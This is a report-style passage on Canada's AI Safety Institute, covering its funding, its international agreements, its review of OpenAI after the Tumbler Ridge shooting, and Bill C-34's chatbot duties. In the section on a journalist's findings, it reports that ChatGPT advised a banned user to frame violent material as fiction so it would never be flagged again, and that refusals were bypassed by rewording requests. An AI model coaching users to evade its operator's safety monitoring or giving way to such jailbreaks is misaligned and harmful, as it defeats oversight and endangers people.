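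Each of the four projects receives $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year costs $660,000. Extending all four at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million, which exceeds the $1 million commitment, so CIFAR would need more money or would have to extend only some of them.

In one of the four projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is trying to measure very rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, 10,000 tests will probably miss it, but a service with millions of users could produce it every day. Other fields have statistical tools for estimating the probability of rare events, and Jiang wants to adapt them to language models. This work would be useful if the institute one day has to decide whether a model is safe enough.

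Canada also has a memorandum of understanding with Australia on AI safety, which the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) lists under its global role. Their clearest joint product is a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, which the Network published in July 2025. CAISI and Australia jointly lead the Network's work on this topic, so CAISI helps set the research questions in this area.

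### The alarm of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. The heads of some of the largest AI companies called for action, which President Trump strongly opposed. According to The Canadian Press' *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026), such warnings had largely left the headlines while Canada and other countries focused on the economic benefits of AI.

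Solomon's tone changed with the debate. In June 2025 he complained of too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, but at a conference in Montréal on 16 September 2026 he called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". When asked whether AI threatened human existence, he did not answer directly. He said, "We take all the risks seriously," and cited the strategy's $50 million for CAISI as evidence that the government had already acted.

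Solomon and Carney, rather than the institute, handled most of the diplomacy that followed. On 18 September Solomon convened a meeting of like-minded ministers on AI safety. Three days later Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations General Assembly. ISED mentioned both when it announced the renewed British partnership in October, but did not mention a role for CAISI in either.

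Solomon and Carney also proposed an international "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system and which Carney once chaired. On 22 September, Solomon said he had discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts that day and that the board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg. When reporters asked the next day whether Canada was leading these efforts, he pointed to domestic legislation and the investment in LawZero, according to The Canadian Press (*AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety*, 2026).

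CAISI's clearest role came on 13 October, when Solomon renewed the partnership with Britain during a visit to London. The two governments had first agreed to cooperate on AI safety in May 2024, before CAISI existed. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) recommits CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to working together. The governments plan to:

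- develop compatible security standards for AI
- share more information, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance where appropriate
- hold regular exchanges on the abilities and risks of frontier models and on ways to test them

They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These could help CAISI most, since it would learn from people who test frontier models regularly. But the governments committed only to exploring these, and announced no budget or date for a first joint evaluation. They describe Canada as contributing strength in research and Britain expertise in testing, which matches CAISI's record so far.

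Canada joined the Paris call for AI safety and security on 9 November, along with five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. CAISI could still use the declaration to ask the companies that signed for access to their models, although no such role has been announced for it.

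The next day, in Vancouver, Solomon said CAISI "looks at model testing, model evaluations, model release, and incident reporting". *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’* (Jäger 2026) quotes him describing the proposed board in almost the same terms, as a way for countries to cooperate on model testing, evaluation, incident reporting and release. Solomon did not say that CAISI would take part, though it would be the obvious Canadian participant. On 3 December he told reporters at a cybersecurity conference that the world needed the board very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

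## The review of OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

CAISI studied the risks of AI in general until 2026, when Solomon asked it to examine OpenAI after a mass shooting by a ChatGPT user whom the company had banned. OpenAI gave the institute access within two months of the attack. The government has published neither the terms of the review nor any findings, and its last known update on the review's progress was on 14 April 2026.

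### A banned account and two meetings

OpenAI suspended the attacker's account in June 2025 over posts describing gun violence but did not tell the police, according to Tech Newsday's *Canada ‘disappointed’ as OpenAI fails to offer new safety protocols* (2026). The Wall Street Journal later reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to tell the police. The attacker opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 killed eight people, six of them children, at home and at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge.

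OpenAI decided that this user did not meet its internal threshold for reporting someone to the police. The company has since said that under its revised rules it would report the user's first account if it discovered it today (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*). That amounts to an admission that the old threshold was too high for this case.

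Solomon summoned OpenAI's senior safety staff to Ottawa after news of the ban came out. He wanted details of the threshold and the company's safety protocols, according to Unpublished's *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge* (2026). After the meeting on 24 February, he complained that "no substantial new safety measures were presented", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026).

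Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made further commitments to Solomon in March. He agreed to set up a direct line to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and to direct users in distress to local support services. He also agreed to review cases OpenAI had already flagged and report any that met the new standard, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. The company also promised a report on its new systems for identifying high-risk users.

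Solomon said he had told OpenAI that all options were on the table and that it must "protect our children or the hammer comes down". The government then announced that Solomon would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*).

### Access to "protocols"

On 10 April, at the Liberal party's convention in Montréal, Solomon promised "accountability" and said that CAISI had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report.

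No public definition of "protocols" has appeared. The word probably refers to OpenAI's rules for dealing with dangerous users, which determine when its software flags a conversation, which employees then read it and when they call the police. That would be narrower than the March request to examine the model. It is unclear whether CAISI saw the attacker's conversations.

A reviewer can judge from the rules whether the threshold was sensible. The reviewer would have to test the model to learn how easily a user can talk ChatGPT out of a refusal, and read the records of the case to learn whether employees followed the rules.

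It is just as unclear whether CAISI's staff read internal documents or only heard a presentation, and whether OpenAI has a right to check the report before publication. In July, CAISI advised evaluators to explain the purpose and method of their tests. It would be reasonable to expect the same of this review, but no such explanation is public.

### What Solomon told the Senate

Solomon gave his fullest account of the review on 14 April, when senators questioned him. He said he had made five requests of OpenAI, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He asked the company to involve Canadian mental health and legal experts when deciding whether to escalate a case, and to contact the RCMP directly, because its own system reported to the FBI. He also asked it to reassess what it had flagged in the past year and to "open up the door" to CAISI.

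Solomon described the institute as an adviser that was looking at OpenAI's systems on his instructions and would report back to him to help the government choose a suitable form of regulation. He did not claim that it could demand anything from OpenAI or publish its findings on its own authority, which is consistent with its lack of statutory powers.

Senator David Arnot asked whether Canada would continue to let organisations set their own standards. Solomon replied that the government would "not rely simply on self-regulation". He said the government needed good information to make good law, and that he would respond when he received CAISI's assessment.

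He was therefore still waiting for it on 14 April. No finished report had been made public by early December. CAISI may have given him one privately, but its findings are not publicly known.

Solomon was also beginning to apply similar scrutiny to Anthropic. He had met the company's leaders that morning to discuss Claude Mythos, a model it was withholding from general release because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. He told senators that CAISI was taking part in those talks too and that he had asked Anthropic about its rules for escalating dangerous cases, but he would not give details.

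### What a journalist found

In *Mother Jones* on 24 September, Mark Follman gave the first public description of the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. He reported that the attacker had used the second account to tell the chatbot about the ban on the first. ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier content and advised presenting violent material as fictional or hypothetical, so that it would "never get flagged again". It still refused some requests, but the attacker got round the refusals by repeating the requests or changing them slightly.

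Follman could not establish whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account. He told Vennavally-Rao that he had sent the company detailed questions for months and that it had declined to answer any of them. OpenAI has said it is now better at detecting repeat offenders. The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about the company.

A review of written protocols could easily have missed this workaround. Testing the model would have been more likely to catch it, since asking for forbidden material as fiction is a common jailbreak. If CAISI did find the problem, it could have told other companies to check for it by publishing even a short warning.

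### Consent or compulsion

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. CAISI had its access 45 days after Solomon's first meeting with OpenAI, while a law would have taken years. OpenAI also changed how it deals with Canadian police, although no Canadian law required it to. Its engineers may well speak more freely to researchers who want to understand a system than to inspectors who can fine the company.

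All this was enough to obtain promises, but someone still has to check whether OpenAI kept them. Under the voluntary approach, that depends on OpenAI and Solomon, who both have reasons to stay quiet. OpenAI controls what CAISI sees and would be embarrassed by a finding that it had fallen short. Solomon ordered the review and receives the report, but he is also the minister responsible for persuading Canadians to adopt AI, and a finding that the promises had achieved little would embarrass him.

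Some secrecy is justified, because dangerous users could stay just below OpenAI's exact threshold if it were public. But to address this problem, CAISI itself advises evaluators to let governments see more than the public does. The institute could publish a summary of what it examined, what was wrong and whether OpenAI had fixed it, without explaining how to avoid detection.

The method would probably also work less well without a crisis. OpenAI gave access after a mass shooting, while a minister was publicly threatening it. A company not facing a scandal has less reason to agree, though Anthropic's talks with Ottawa over Mythos suggest that some will cooperate anyway.

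Britain's institute tests frontier models regularly but, like Canada's, depends on companies' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the "lack of statutory powers for model access" among ten gaps in Britain's approach. Others include the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims and of compulsory incident reporting.

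Canadians could compel OpenAI to act through the courts or through a proposed regulator. Families affected by the shooting have sued OpenAI in California, and British Columbia was preparing its own suit by July, according to Digital Journal's *Canada province preparing lawsuit against OpenAI over school shooting* (2026). The federal government wants to create the regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, through Bill C-34.

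| | CAISI's review | Digital Safety Commission, if C-34 passes | Civil court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls access to documents? | OpenAI | The Commission, whose inspectors could require information | The judge, who can order disclosure |
| Who controls publication? | Apparently the minister, within any terms OpenAI set | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The judge, unless the parties settle |
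| What remedy is available? | None directly; the minister can make requests or propose a law | Compliance orders and fines | Mainly damages |

Courts have the strongest powers over evidence, but they are slow and deal with harm after it happens, and a settlement could keep much of the evidence private. The Commission would be better placed to act before anyone is hurt. The government has in effect accepted the case for it. Its explanation of the bill, *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, argues that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms.

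### The chatbot bill

Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It was the government's third attempt at an online harms law (Geist, 2026, *Everything All At Once*). The first did not get beyond a consultation in 2021, and the second, Bill C-63, died in the same prorogation as AIDA.

The bill came in June, 57 days after Solomon told senators that CAISI's assessment would help the government choose the right regulation. It covered chatbots, though in April he had not said directly whether it would. There is no public evidence that the institute influenced the decision to cover chatbots, but it may have done so privately.

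C-34 would be among the first Canadian statutes to put safety duties directly on companies that run chatbots, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). The text, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), covers publicly accessible chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship, such as friendship or therapy. Their operators would have to:

- reduce the risk that the chatbot gives users harmful content
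- make sure that someone or something intervenes in a crisis
- reduce the risk of certain harmful behaviour by the chatbot itself
- submit a digital safety plan to the Commission

The bill's definition of harmful content may not cover the Tumbler Ridge case. Content counts as inciting violence only if it "actively encourages" or threatens a violent act, and a chatbot that answers a hypothetical question about an attack may do neither. The definition of terrorist content includes training and expertise, but only for violence with a political, religious or ideological purpose. The duties on crises and harmful behaviour might close this gap, depending on the regulations.

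The bill would also let the Commission issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New Digital Safety Regime Raises the Bar for Social Media Platforms*. Guidance is weaker than a legal duty to report, but a strict duty would lead to more false alarms. Solomon told the Senate that AI companies handle 2.5 billion messages a day. A filter that wrongly flagged one message in a million would produce 2,500 false alarms daily, each exposing someone's private conversation. Setting a workable threshold is as much a technical problem as a legal one, and CAISI's assessment of OpenAI should help with it.

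GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, puts the maximum penalty for a company at $20 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Cole reported a lower maximum in November, $10 million or 3%. The bill treats administrative penalties and offences separately, which may explain the difference.

Much else depends on regulations that the government has not written. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the AI safety advocate who had found CAISI's budget too small, called the chatbot rules a good first step whose effect would depend on the details. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wanted Ottawa to go further and address chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, according to rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026). During the debate in October, one MP defended the gaps by claiming that a bill settling every issue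 would run to 1,500 pages. Geist (2026) found this claim implausible in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*.

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association said that platforms anxious to avoid fines could suppress controversial but lawful speech, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Most of the public debate has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for children under 16, and chatbots have received less attention.

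The House heritage committee began its hearings in November, and Miller told it on 1 December that he was open to amendments. By 5 December one day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. OpenAI's dealings with CAISI will therefore remain voluntary well into 2027 at least, unless Parliament moves unusually fast.

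Even then, the new powers would belong to the Commission. Neither the bill's summary nor its table of provisions mentions CAISI, though the table lists consultation with the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the Privacy Commissioner and the RCMP. The heritage minister would be responsible for the act by default, while CAISI would stay in Solomon's part of the government.

CAISI could still become the Commission's technical adviser, though the government has announced no such arrangement. The bill has a clause on agreements for sharing information, and a regulator that has to judge chatbot safety plans will need people who can test chatbots. The Commission's powers might also give CAISI's researchers access without having to wait for a company to offer it.
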